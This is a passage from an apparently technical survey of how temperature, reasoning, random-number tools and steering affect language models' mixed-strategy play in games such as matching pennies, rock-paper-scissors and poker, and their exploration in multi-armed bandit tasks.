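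The results may not apply to models that reason before they answer, because the models in GTBench's sweep and GAMA-Bench's default games answered without reasoning first. An experiment could isolate the effect of sampled reasoning by varying the temperature only during the reasoning and then always taking the most probable answer token.

None of the four sweeps included an opponent that adapts its strategy to exploit a predictable player. The sweeps can show that randomness causes mistakes or helps copies of a model make different choices, but they provide little evidence of how well it protects a model against such an opponent.

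## Games that reward unpredictable play

An opponent who learns a player's habits can exploit greedy play most easily. The odds formula from the theory section shows that a higher temperature brings the probabilities of two moves closer together, but not whether a real model's probabilities get close enough to make its play harder to exploit. To play a mixed strategy, a player has to recognise that the game calls for randomising, choose the right probabilities and then pick moves with those probabilities. Temperature most directly affects the last step.

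### Carrying out a stated probability

Researchers can test execution on its own by stating the probabilities in the prompt. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 separate times. When the requested probability of "1" was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer in only 2 of the 100 trials. All eight models they tested gave the more likely digit nearly every time. Raising Gemini's temperature from its default of 1 to the maximum of 2 had essentially no effect, likely because Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers. If every reasoning trace concludes that the more likely digit is the right answer, a higher temperature changes the wording of the trace but not the answer.

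The probabilities stated in the prompt also overrode strong preferences. Gemini picked "sun" over "moon" up to 98 percent of the time when the two had equal probabilities, but never when the prompt gave "sun" 49 percent.

Foster ran a similar task on newer models, with letters instead of digits and nine requested probabilities from 1 to 99 percent. The table shows how often three open-weight models chose the named letter at T = 1 when they answered without reasoning first.

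| Requested share | Qwen3.8 | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0% | 56% |
| 10% | 12% | 0% | 65% |
| 25% | 21% | 0% | 69% |
| 33% | 31% | 0% | 71% |
| 50% | 66% | 75% | 81% |

For Qwen3.8, the average gap between the requested and observed shares fell from 17.6 percentage points at a temperature of 0.25 to 9.1 points at 1, then rose slightly to 9.5 at 1.25. Qwen3.8 chose the named letter too often when the requested share was 1 percent and too rarely when it was 25 percent. Raising the temperature further can't close the gap, because it pushes both shares towards one half, which reduces the second error but increases the first. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter in 23,040 immediate answers with unequal probabilities, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5.

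Reasoning made the choices more rigid. At T = 1, Qwen3.8's average gap doubled to 18.4 points when it reasoned before choosing. With reasoning, the six models in the study, which also included Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had gaps between 15.5 and 18.7 points. A player who always chose the more likely letter, and tossed a fair coin when both were equally likely, would have a gap of 15.4 points.

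Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with one correct answer discourages models from varying their answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, provide evidence that instruction tuning, the further training that teaches models to follow requests, plays at least some part in this. They used models to stand in for survey respondents and compared tuned models with the base models they came from. The tuned models were worse at sampling in every family, and the gap widened with each stage of tuning. More training on ordinary text did not change the gap. The tuned models could still describe the distribution accurately when asked for it in one answer.

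In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models played rock-paper-scissors at T = 1, with no tokens excluded from sampling, against a program that could read their probabilities. If the spellings of "rock" together had a 90 percent probability, the program played paper. Aligned models, which are base models trained further to act as assistants, did worse than base models because they put more of their probability on a single move.

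Once training has concentrated a model's probabilities heavily on a few options, ordinary temperatures can't spread them back out. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that Phi-4, asked for a random number from 1 to 5, gave only 3 and 4 at every temperature tested. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports stopping its coin-flip tests at a temperature of 1.5 because higher temperatures produced random text with no readable flip.

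### Matching pennies from 0.25 to 2

In Foster's main experiment, from November 2026, the model also chooses the probabilities. The experiment uses a general form of the matching-pennies game from the first section, where u is a base prize in dollars and k multiplies Row's prize for matching on Top. Each cell lists Row's prize first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
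| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

As in the first section, Row plays Top half the time in equilibrium, whatever k is. If Column plays Left with probability r, Row expects kur + u(1 − r) from Top and ur + 2u(1 − r) from Bottom. In equilibrium, these are equal, so r = 1/k. Foster used k values of 2, 4 and 8, for which Column plays Left 50, 25 and 12.5 percent of the time.

Each model played both roles at base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000, which don't affect the equilibrium. The prompt described a single game against "another participant", named the moves with neutral letters and didn't mention randomising. Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, combining three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning them to the moves and both orders of listing them. Each open-weight model gave 40 valid answers to every version, each in a fresh conversation.

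Foster ran the temperature sweep only on the open-weight models answering immediately. Foster planned to test seven temperatures from 0.25 to 2, with top-p set to 1 and no top-k limit, but dropped a temperature if fewer than 95 percent of a model's first answers were valid. Qwen3.8 failed that test at 1.5, Gemma 4 at 2 and Nemotron at 1.25. The table compares the lowest temperature with the highest one each model passed. A prompt counts as fixed if at least 95 percent of the answers to it were the same.

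| Measure | Qwen3.8, 0.25 → 1.25 | Gemma 4, 0.25 → 1.5 | Nemotron, 0.25 → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's less common move | 9.3% → 31.4% | 1.5% → 6.9% | 18.4% → 36.1% |
| Fixed prompts, out of 216 | 122 → 2 | 201 → 152 | 75 → 0 |
| Row's share of Top at k = 8 (equilibrium 50%) | 76.7% → 65.1% | 97.2% → 96.5% | 60.0% → 55.4% |
| Column's share of Left at k = 8 (equilibrium 12.5%) | 57.2% → 54.2% | 28.1% → 31.7% | 59.2% → 53.7% |

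A fair coin would average about 44 percent on the first measure, because 40 tosses rarely split exactly in half. Qwen3.8 and Nemotron moved much of the way toward that figure. Gemma 4 barely moved, which suggests that its preference for one letter was extreme on most prompts. A model that favours one letter by 10,000 to 1 at a temperature of 1 would still favour it by 464 to 1 at 1.5, and the odds would fall to 2 to 1 only at about 13. At a temperature of 2, 13 percent of Gemma 4's answers were already invalid.

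Raising the temperature brought Row's play closer to equilibrium, but it moved Gemma 4's play as Column further away. Gemma 4 was already choosing Left 28 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent at equilibrium. The other two models chose Left more than half the time at every temperature. Raising the temperature can bring such a share down towards 50 percent, which is still well above the equilibrium.

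### Even shares from fixed choices

A model can choose each action about half the time overall without mixing. With a base prize of $100 and k = 4, Gemma 4 played Row at T = 1 and chose Top in half of its 480 immediate answers, as equilibrium requires. But it chose Top all 240 times when Top came first in the prompt and never when Top came second. A Column player who knew the order could win every game and earn $200 each time, instead of the $150 expected in equilibrium.

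Nemotron's choices depended on the letters instead. In the same game it chose Top 54 percent of the time overall, but 28 percent when Top was labeled W and listed second, and 80 percent when it was labeled Z and listed first. These biases average out only because Foster used every letter and order equally often. A deployed program that always writes its prompt the same way would get the full bias of that version. Secretly shuffling the order before each game would produce an even mixture from Gemma 4 in this case, but the randomness would come from the shuffle.

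The same problem affects models that reason. At k = 2, where the payoffs favour neither move, Gemma 4 as Row chose the letter that came first in all 1,440 of its reasoned answers, and its overall share of Top was 50 percent. Counting answers separately for each version of the prompt reveals this pattern. Varying the temperature would not have revealed it, since Gemma 4 picked the first letter in 77 to 79 percent of its immediate answers throughout the sweep.

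### Working out the mixture and then picking a move

Reasoning models usually recognise that these games have a mixed equilibrium. Foster read 68 reasoned answers from four models at k = 4 and k = 8. All 48 answers from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 tried to compute the equilibrium mixture, and nearly all got it right, but each then argued for one move. One answer from Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

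When the models reasoned before answering as Row, they mostly chose Top, the move that can win the large prize. At k = 8, each of the six models chose it in 95 to 99.7 percent of its reasoned answers, about the same as the 96 percent of people in the 2001 experiment that Foster's game comes from. Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing Column, predicted that Row would go for the large prize and always chose Right at k = 4 and k = 8.

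Two of the models came fairly close to equilibrium as Column, apparently by accident. At k = 8, Gemma 4 chose Left in 14.7 percent of its reasoned answers and Haiku in 16.7 percent, against an equilibrium of 12.5 percent. In the answers Foster read, the usual reason for choosing Right was its larger equilibrium probability. The models chose Left when they treated the two moves as equally good and picked the one with the higher combined earnings. The choice therefore depended on which argument the model happened to reach. Neither argument involves aiming for a 12.5 percent share, and Gemma 4's share barely changed between k = 4 and k = 8, although the equilibrium share halves.

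Yang and Zhang also found that models could work out a strategy but fail to follow it. In their version of matching pennies, the player who wants to match should choose heads 40 percent of the time. The models could derive the correct mixture, but when the payoffs changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 switched abruptly between always and never choosing heads. Three other models responded irregularly to the changes.

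Whether the models recognized this kind of game depended on its wording. Yang and Zhang gave them a nearly identical game, framed as a story about a start-up choosing between a luxury and an affordable product while a larger rival tries to match its choice. The start-up earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the rival matches. Choosing luxury 60 percent of the time guarantees an average of $6 million. In the answer printed in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose luxury because it reasoned that the rival would expect it to pursue the $15 million. A rival that anticipated this reasoning would also choose luxury, leaving the start-up with nothing.

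### Rock-paper-scissors

A model playing rock-paper-scissors doesn't need to work out the probabilities, because the answer, one third for each move, is well known. In *Playing games with Large language models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o mini play it at T = 1 with seven different prompts. In single games the model played rock 77 percent of the time, paper 12 percent and scissors 11 percent. An opponent who always played paper would win 77 percent of those games and lose 11 percent.

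Asking for randomness made the bias worse. With one of Vidler and Walsh's prompts, the model played rock 75 percent of the time. Adding the word "randomly" raised the share to 90 percent, and it was 87 percent when they also explained that randomising was optimal. Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, found a similar bias in the small open-weight model Mistral v0.3, although it could state the equilibrium of both matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors when asked. It played heads in 78 percent of 1,000 games of matching pennies, and in 82 percent when instructed to play the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors it never played paper. With the same instruction, it played scissors 75 percent of the time.

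GPT-4o mini's play was more balanced over 100 repeated rounds, when it could see the earlier moves. Averaged over the prompts, it played rock 40 percent, paper 43 percent and scissors 17 percent of the time, but this varied with the prompt. In one game of 1,000 rounds between two copies of the model, it played rock 87 percent of the time and 80 percent of the rounds were ties. The copies won 92 and 104 rounds, while players who chose evenly among the three moves would each win about 333 on average. Vidler and Walsh suggest that the model may have been playing to avoid losses. A simpler explanation is that each copy favored rock regardless of the other's moves. This fits almost as well, because two players who independently chose moves with those frequencies would tie 77 percent of the time.

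### Sequences that are too even

Showing a model its own past choices corrects how often it picks each option more reliably than it makes those choices unpredictable. In Foster's task with stated probabilities, each model also made runs of ten decisions with a record of its previous choices. When the prompt asked for equal probabilities, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49 and 55 percent of the time. They did so by alternating, switching letters between 80 and 99 percent of the time. An opponent could predict most of those choices by assuming that the model would switch every time.

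All 48 of Gemma 4's runs contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce an exact split in about 12. When asked to choose a named letter with probability one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 runs, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. When the probabilities were unequal, the frontier models and Nemotron seldom chose the less likely letter at all, even when shown the record.

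Yang and Zhang saw the same correction within a single output. When they asked for two answers at a probability of 49 percent, the models almost always gave "0" and then "1", so the average was close to the requested probability but the order was predictable. When they asked for ten answers at once, the tenth still didn't follow the requested probability. Generating a long list and keeping the last item would therefore use extra tokens and still produce a poor random choice.

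### Avoiding a copy of oneself

Randomness can also help players who have no opponent to fool. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 16 language models and 301 people answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group only had to give a valid answer, another earned a reward for matching a partner's answer, and a third earned one for giving a different answer. The table shows the share of pairs who gave the same answer. Each model was paired with a copy of itself.

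| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match a partner | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from a partner | 27% | 4% |

If a model chooses answer i with probability pᵢ, two copies sampling independently agree with probability Σ pᵢ². Copies that use greedy decoding on the same prompt always agree, which is the best result when the goal is to match and the worst when the goal is to differ. Copies that choose uniformly among n answers agree 1/n of the time, or about 4 percent for the 26 letters of the alphabet.

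The temperature test mentioned in the first section covered ten of the models. The highest setting reduced agreement between copies in all three tasks, and the lowest raised it. Raising the temperature therefore helped copies that had to differ and hurt those that had to match, but the models were still worse than people at differing.

The models knew many valid answers. When each copy of a model was told to list up to 100 of them and then pick one at random, two copies agreed 12 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the same models in the original task, where the copies had to give different answers. The picks were still far from evenly spread over the lists. Pairing two different models reduced agreement further, to 8 percent, without any instruction to randomise. In their reasoning for the original task, the models mostly looked for obscure answers, and copies of one model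 tend to consider the same answer obscure.

### Giving the model a random number

A program can supply the randomness. To play a move with probability 0.25, for example, a model can request a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and play the move if the number is below 0.25. This works for any probability and doesn't depend on the model's token probabilities, as long as the model follows the rule and the opponent can't see the number.

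Foster gave all six models such a tool, with reasoning on, and let them decide whether to use it. In the next table, error is the average gap in percentage points between the observed shares and the stated or equilibrium probabilities. The last column shows an estimate of how much more an opponent could earn than its equilibrium payoff. Foster used half of the model's answers to choose the opponent's best reply to each prompt and the other half to measure that reply's payoff. Arrows run from results without the tool to results with it.

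| Model | Error, stated probabilities | Game decisions using the tool, k = 4 and 8 | Error in the game | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 → 2.1 | 99% | 17.3 → 2.2 | 26% → −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 85% | 19.5 → 4.8 | 24% → 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 → 1.0 | 94% | 25.2 → 5.4 | 56% → 14% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 → 1.4 | 62% | 22.2 → 8.5 | 22% → 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 → 3.0 | 62% | 17.1 → 12.0 | 16% → 7% |
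| Gemma 4 | 17.6 → 0.9 | 7% | 18.5 → 19.1 | 24% → 11% |

When the prompt stated the probabilities, the tool almost eliminated the error. Because the samples are finite, even a perfect randomiser would show an error of about 2.5 points for Haiku, Luna and Gemini and 1.3 for the others. No temperature in the sweep brought the error close to these levels.

In the game itself, Gemma 4 used the tool for 98 percent of its decisions at k = 2, where neither move looked better, but hardly ever when the large prize made Top attractive. Nemotron used it almost every time, yet as Column at k = 8 it still chose Left in 31 percent of its decisions, well above 12.5 percent. It made too few decisions without drawing a number to explain that gap, so it must often have drawn one and applied the wrong probability.

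Some of these errors hurt the model less than the opponent's gain suggests, because matching pennies with a multiplier of 8 isn't zero-sum. If Column mixes evenly instead of playing Left one time in eight, Row's best average payoff rises from 1.875u to 4.5u, but Column still averages 1.5u, its equilibrium payoff. If the order of the letters determines Column's choice, Column does lose, because Row can then hold it to u.

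Silva's experiments with code show more plainly that the model chose the wrong probabilities. When the prompt asked Mistral to choose with Python code, the model wrote a program that picked heads or tails, or rock, paper or scissors, with equal probability, which is the equilibrium in the standard games. Silva then doubled the stakes whenever paper beat rock, which changes the equilibrium to one quarter rock, one quarter paper and one half scissors. The model's code still picked evenly. An opponent who always plays paper wins a third of a dollar per round on average against this code, however good its random numbers are.

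*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) used a horse-racing game to test separately whether a model chooses to randomise at all. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players pick an unused horse at the same time, and the faster horse earns its player a point. Picking each remaining horse with equal probability is an equilibrium, though not an obvious one. Before each choice, the program privately gave each model a randomly picked horse that it could use or ignore.

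The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the suggestion whatever the prompt said. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to follow it against each other when the prompt explained that random play was the equilibrium. Against the weaker models, they chose their own moves again. This was sensible because the best reply to a predictable opponent is usually a specific move. Each pair played only ten tournaments, and all five models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that models vary in when they choose to randomise than of which current models make that choice well.

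When someone already knows the right mixture, Foster recommends telling the model the probabilities and giving it a tool for making random draws. A program could also ask the model for its probabilities and make the draw itself. Jang and colleagues found that models can describe a distribution, and with this method the model can't skip the draw. The quality of play then depends entirely on whether the probabilities are right.

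### Choosing the probabilities in poker

The equilibrium probabilities are hard to find in poker. If a player bets only with strong hands, the opponent can fold whenever the player bets, so a player at equilibrium sometimes bluffs and sometimes checks with good cards. The right probabilities for one hand depend on how the player would act with all the other hands it might hold. Programs called solvers can approximate the equilibrium, but their output is a table of numbers with no explanation.

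In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) tried to turn such tables into rules that a language model could apply. They trained a small decision tree on more than 250 million decisions from a commercial solver for Texas Hold'em. For each test hand, the method finds another hand in the same situation that the solver plays differently, locates the point where the tree separates the two, and states the difference as a rule in words. The language model is given this rule, but not the solver's answer for the test hand, and outputs a probability for each action.

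In one example, the player holds a ten and a nine, the cards on the table are an eight, a six and a five, and the opponent has raised. A seven would complete a straight. Without help, a model put most of the probability on folding, whereas the solver never folds this hand and mixes calling and raising. The rule contrasted this hand with a jack and a four, which also needs a seven for a straight but which the solver folds. After reading the rule, GPT-5.5 moved towards the solver's mix of calling and raising.

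The researchers tested eight configurations of models from the Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5 families. Error here is the average difference between the model's probability for an action and the solver's.

| What the model received | Average error |
|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| The same, plus the solver's summary numbers | 0.256 |
| The same, plus the hand's path through the tree | 0.173 |
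| The same, plus the rule comparing two hands | 0.100 |

In a decision with three actions, an error of 0.211 means that about 32 percent of the probability is on the wrong actions, and 0.100 means about 15 percent. The raw numbers made the results worse, so the improvement came from the explanation. With the rule, the model's most probable action matched the solver's in 76 percent of cases, up from 57 percent without help. Even when the models' most probable action was already correct, adding the comparison improved the proportions, reducing the error by 39 percent relative to the path alone. In a small version of Liar's Dice, rules built the same way reduced the average error from 0.174 to 0.105.

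Wang and colleagues measured the probabilities that the models wrote down, without requiring the models to sample a move from them. A player built this way would still need an external random draw and a new rule for each hand. Building that rule requires the solver's figures for the hand, so a program that can build it could also sample directly from the solver's mixture.

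## Repeated choices with unknown payoffs

In most of the games so far, players knew from the rules what each outcome was worth. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a one-player game against chance in which the player has to find this out by trying. In each of many rounds, the player chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's payoff, which varies randomly around an average the player doesn't know. Regret here is the player's shortfall relative to one who always chooses the arm with the highest average.

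Exploiting means choosing the arm with the best average payoff so far, and exploring means trying another arm to learn more about it. Too little exploring can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose one arm yields 1 with probability 0.6 and another yields 1 with probability 0.4, and both otherwise yield 0. A player tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the higher average. There is a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the better arm yields 0 on its only trial and the worse arm yields 1. The worse arm's average can then never fall back to 0, so the player never tries the better arm again. Researchers call this a suffix failure, meaning that after some point in the run the player never chooses the best arm again.

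A player can explore without randomness. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the player tries the arm more often. If it is √(1/n) after n tries, an arm with an average of 0.5 after 4 tries scores 1.0, while one with an average of 0.6 after 100 tries scores 0.7, so the player picks the less familiar arm. Psychologists call this directed exploration, because the player seeks out uncertain options. In random exploration, which temperature can provide, the player departs from the best-looking arm by chance.

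A bandit's arms don't respond to the player, so nobody can exploit predictable play, and randomness is useful only for gathering information. That benefit runs out as the player learns, whereas a player in matching pennies has to stay unpredictable in every round. Bandits can test whether a model learns from results and returns to options it has neglected, which also matters against an opponent with unknown habits, but not whether it avoids predictable patterns or anticipates a reply. Failure in a bandit is probably more informative than success, since a model that can't find the better of two arms with fixed payoff odds is unlikely to keep up with an opponent who changes strategy.

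### Temperature and top-p with two arms

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that varied both temperature and top-p. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 each played a space explorer who chose to visit Planet X or Planet Y on each of 100 trials. The prompt listed all earlier trips and their results. In the symmetric version, each planet yielded gold 25 percent of the time. In the asymmetric version, X yielded gold 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent. The models answered with a single token, so they couldn't reason first. Each model played each version 200 times at each of four sampling settings.

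| Temperature | Top-p | Effect on a choice between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
| 1 | 0.5 | Almost always the same as greedy decoding |
| 1 | 1 | Samples from the model's own probabilities |
| 2 | 1 | Flattens those probabilities, then samples |

A top-p of 0.5 nearly always amounts to greedy decoding here, because the more probable of the two tokens usually has at least half of the probability, so the sampler keeps only that token. Raising top-p from 0.5 to 1 at T = 1 therefore effectively switches from greedy play to sampling.

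In the symmetric version, the models picked one planet and stayed there. At T = 0, they made at least four fifths of their choices on a single planet in 90 to 97 percent of runs. At the three settings with a temperature of 0 or 1, the models typically switched after 1 to 4 percent of their losses following the opening trials, so the change in top-p made little difference. At T = 1 with a top-p of 0.5, DeepSeek chose each planet half the time on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.45, close to the 0.5 that would result if it chose only one planet in each run. The standard deviation for people in an earlier experiment was 0.18. At T = 2, DeepSeek switched after about 15 percent of its losses, and its standard deviation fell only to 0.37.

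This rigidity did little harm in the asymmetric version. At T = 0, the models chose the better planet 95 to 98 percent of the time, and Gemini found gold 74 times in 100 trials on average, against 75 for a player who always chose X. The design helped the models because they nearly always started with X, the better planet. The exception was Gemini at T = 2, which switched after half of its losses and a third of its wins, and its average fell to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid answers, but these made up about 2 percent of the total and could directly lower the average by only a point or two. Gemini also chose the better planet only 65 percent of the time, which would lower the expected total to about 57.

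To describe the strategy behind these choices, the researchers fitted a learning model. After each trip, the estimated value V of the chosen planet moves towards the result r, which is 1 for gold and 0 for nothing:

V ← V + A(r − V)

A is the learning rate. The player then chooses by quantal response, with a parameter λ between 0 and 5. The fitted learning rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 in the symmetric version and from 0.17 to 0.33 in the asymmetric one, so a single result moved an estimate at most a third of the way toward that result. The fitted λ was above 4.98 in every case except Gemini at T = 2 in the asymmetric version, where it was about 0.93. Wang and colleagues conclude that higher temperature and top-p mainly change how the behaviour looks, while learning stays slow and choices stay nearly deterministic.

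The low switching rates support this conclusion better than the fitted λ does, because the fit capped λ at 5. With λ at 5 and correct estimates of 0.75 and 0.25, a player picks the better planet 92 percent of the time, less often than these models did at T = 0. If one planet has an estimate of 0.25 and the other is untried at 0, the player stays with the first only 78 percent of the time. The models were more rigid than the formula allows with λ at 5, so a temperature change that lowered the true λ from 40 to 20 would have left the estimate at 5. The formula also has no term for a habit of repeating the last choice. Wang and colleagues suggest adding one, and acknowledge that estimates at the cap could mean the formula is wrong.

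### Five arms and a falling temperature

With more arms, a model that commits early is more likely to commit to a bad one. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) gave Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, five coloured buttons. One paid 1 with probability 0.6, and the others each paid 1 with probability 0.4. Before each of 500 presses, the prompt listed how often the model had pressed each button and the average reward. A run counted as a suffix failure if the model never pressed the best button in the second half. The table compares the model's results over 20 runs per setting with those of UCB and of DORA, the researchers' own method.

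| Player | Suffix failures | Share of best button | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| T = 0.7 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| T = 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| T = 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
| T falling from 2 to 0 | 0% | 70% | 37.2 |
| DORA | 0% | 70% | 28.7 |
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |

Pressing buttons at random would give an expected regret of 80, so the model did no better than chance at temperatures up to 1. The figures for temperatures 0 and 0.7 match what would happen if the model pressed a single button throughout each run and that button was the best one in two runs out of 20. A program that tried every button once and then always chose the one with the highest average had a regret of 48.5. Greedy choice therefore does not fully explain the model's regret, since the model apparently never tried most of the buttons. Suffix failures reached 95 percent in two other tests, one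 at T = 1 with 200 presses and one at T = 0 with nine buttons.

A temperature of 1.5 eliminated suffix failures over 500 presses, but the model still pressed a worse button about a third of the time. Performance improves abruptly between 1 and 1.5, perhaps because a few random presses of other buttons add those buttons' average payoffs to the prompt, where the model can compare them.

Lowering the temperature during a run, to explore early and exploit later, helped only partly. Over 200 presses, this schedule had a regret of 21.7, compared with 28.5 at a constant temperature of 1.5. Over 500 presses, it did slightly worse than the constant temperature, although the model pressed the best button slightly more often. Invalid answers, which earned nothing, may explain this. The rewards and regrets are consistent with about 10 percent invalid answers under the schedule and 3 percent at 1.5, which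 is plausible because the schedule starts at 2. With Qwen-2.5 7B, another small model, the schedule had the same suffix failure rate, 90 percent, and the same regret as greedy decoding.

DORA randomises among complete actions instead of tokens. It prompts the model for a list of candidate actions and scores each by the average and variance of its tokens' log-probabilities, which favours actions whose tokens are all fairly probable. It then samples an action with a softmax over these scores. The parameter that multiplies the scores rises from 0, where every candidate is equally likely, to 40. Halfway through the run it is only about 3, which makes a candidate 4.5 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores half a point lower. DORA had the lowest regret of any method that used the model, and it can explore widely without making the text incoherent.

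### Temperature and human exploration

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. One has two arms with fixed average payoffs and lasts ten rounds. The other has four arms whose average payoffs drift over 300 rounds. The researchers described each player by three numbers: how strongly its choices depend on the estimated payoffs, how much it favours uncertain arms and how much it tends to repeat its last choice.

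In a later test in March 2026, they compared low, default and high temperatures on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They found no systematic shift in exploration strategy in either task, and the fitted values changed only slightly, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges. Under quantal response theory, choices should have followed payoffs less closely as the temperature rose. One possible reason they didn't is that a fixed habit, such as preferring one arm's label, also makes choices follow payoffs less closely. The fit would then count the habit as random exploration, and a moderate change in temperature would not remove it.

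Asking the models to think out loud changed their behaviour more. In the two-armed task, the preference for uncertain arms rose from −0.22 to 2.55 for DeepSeek and from −0.11 to 1.67 for Gemini, compared with 1.08 for people. In the drifting task, Gemini's regret fell from 3,686 to 1,504, close to the human average of 1,509, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 3,599 to 2,473. All the models still had a negative fitted preference for uncertain arms in that task, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the models that improved lacked effective directed exploration.

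### How a choice hardens

In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) studied when Mixtral-8x7B, now an old model, commits to one of two buttons. The model wrote a short thought before each press. Each button's payoffs varied around its average with a standard deviation of 10. The model usually settled on one button after a few rounds, even when both averages were 100.

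In rounds 4 and 17 of an example run, the researchers cut off the response after each token, generated 20 continuations and counted how many ended with the first button. In round 4, the share changed as the thought progressed, so the choice became fixed only as the model wrote, much as answers did in the study of forking tokens. In round 17, the thought made no difference to the button the model pressed, apparently because the history in the prompt had settled the choice before the model began to write. Sampling different words at that stage produces different justifications for the same button, so raising the temperature had almost no effect on the entropy of the model's choices until its output became unreadable.

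The researchers then changed the model's internal signals, or activations, directly. For many rounds of recorded play, they took the activations z at the end of the prompt and estimated the entropy h of the choice from 25 sampled responses. They combined these into a steering vector:

u = (1/Z) Σ h (z − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average activation over the run and Z is the sum of all the entropies. The vector u points from a run's typical activations towards those that came before more varied choices. Adding a multiple of u at a middle layer while the model wrote its response raised the entropy of its choices far more than temperature could. In its thoughts, the model also mentioned uncertainty and testing the other button more often. A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect. A vector computed from the button task also worked when the prompt described slot machines.

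Rahn and colleagues show that a model can vary its choices when an intervention targets its uncertainty instead of its wording. Their main results measure how varied the choices became, not how much the model earned.

### Noise in a guess and noise in a move

Temperature has been more useful inside algorithms that sample a guess about the payoffs and then act on it. In Thompson sampling, the classic example, the player keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average payoff, draws one value from each distribution and chooses the arm with the highest draw. If each payoff is 0 or 1 and the player initially treats every average as equally likely, an arm's distribution after s successes and f failures is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), which narrows as evidence accumulates. Posterior-sampling best response applies the same idea to an opponent's strategy.

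In every row of the next table, arm A has paid off 60 percent of the time and arm B 50 percent. The rows differ only in the amount of evidence. The last column is for a player who randomizes the move itself, using quantal response to the two averages with λ = 10.

| Successes on A | Successes on B | Thompson sampling picks B | Noisy move picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 1 of 2 | 36% | 27% |
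| 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 8% | 27% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | under 0.001% | 27% |

Thompson sampling tries B often while B might still be the better arm and almost stops once the evidence against B is strong. The noisy player keeps choosing B at the same rate, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Reducing the noise over time would fix that, but a schedule would reduce it equally for an arm the player has tried twice and one it has tried a hundred times.

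Ordinary sampling at T = 1 would amount to Thompson sampling if a language model gave each arm a probability equal to the chance that the arm was best. Any other temperature would distort the choice. The small models in the five-button test instead put nearly all their probability on one button before they had any evidence for it.

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) splits the algorithm among three calls to a model. One call keeps a written summary of what the player knows and how uncertain it is, another samples a plausible hypothesis from that summary, and a third chooses the best action as if the hypothesis were true. Arumugam and Griffiths tested GPT-4o on five arms with the same payoffs as in Gurjar's test, for 100 steps and 20 trials per setting, and varied only the temperature of the call that samples the hypothesis. At a temperature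 of 1.2, regret was lower than for classic Thompson sampling. At 1 or below, the sampled hypothesis often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, which made the player nearly greedy.

The higher temperature helped because it made the hypotheses more varied, while the final call still picked the best arm under each one. The win over the classic algorithm is weaker evidence because it comes from only 20 trials and a short run, in which a player who explores less can come out ahead. Arumugam and Griffiths caution against broad claims of superiority from so few trials.

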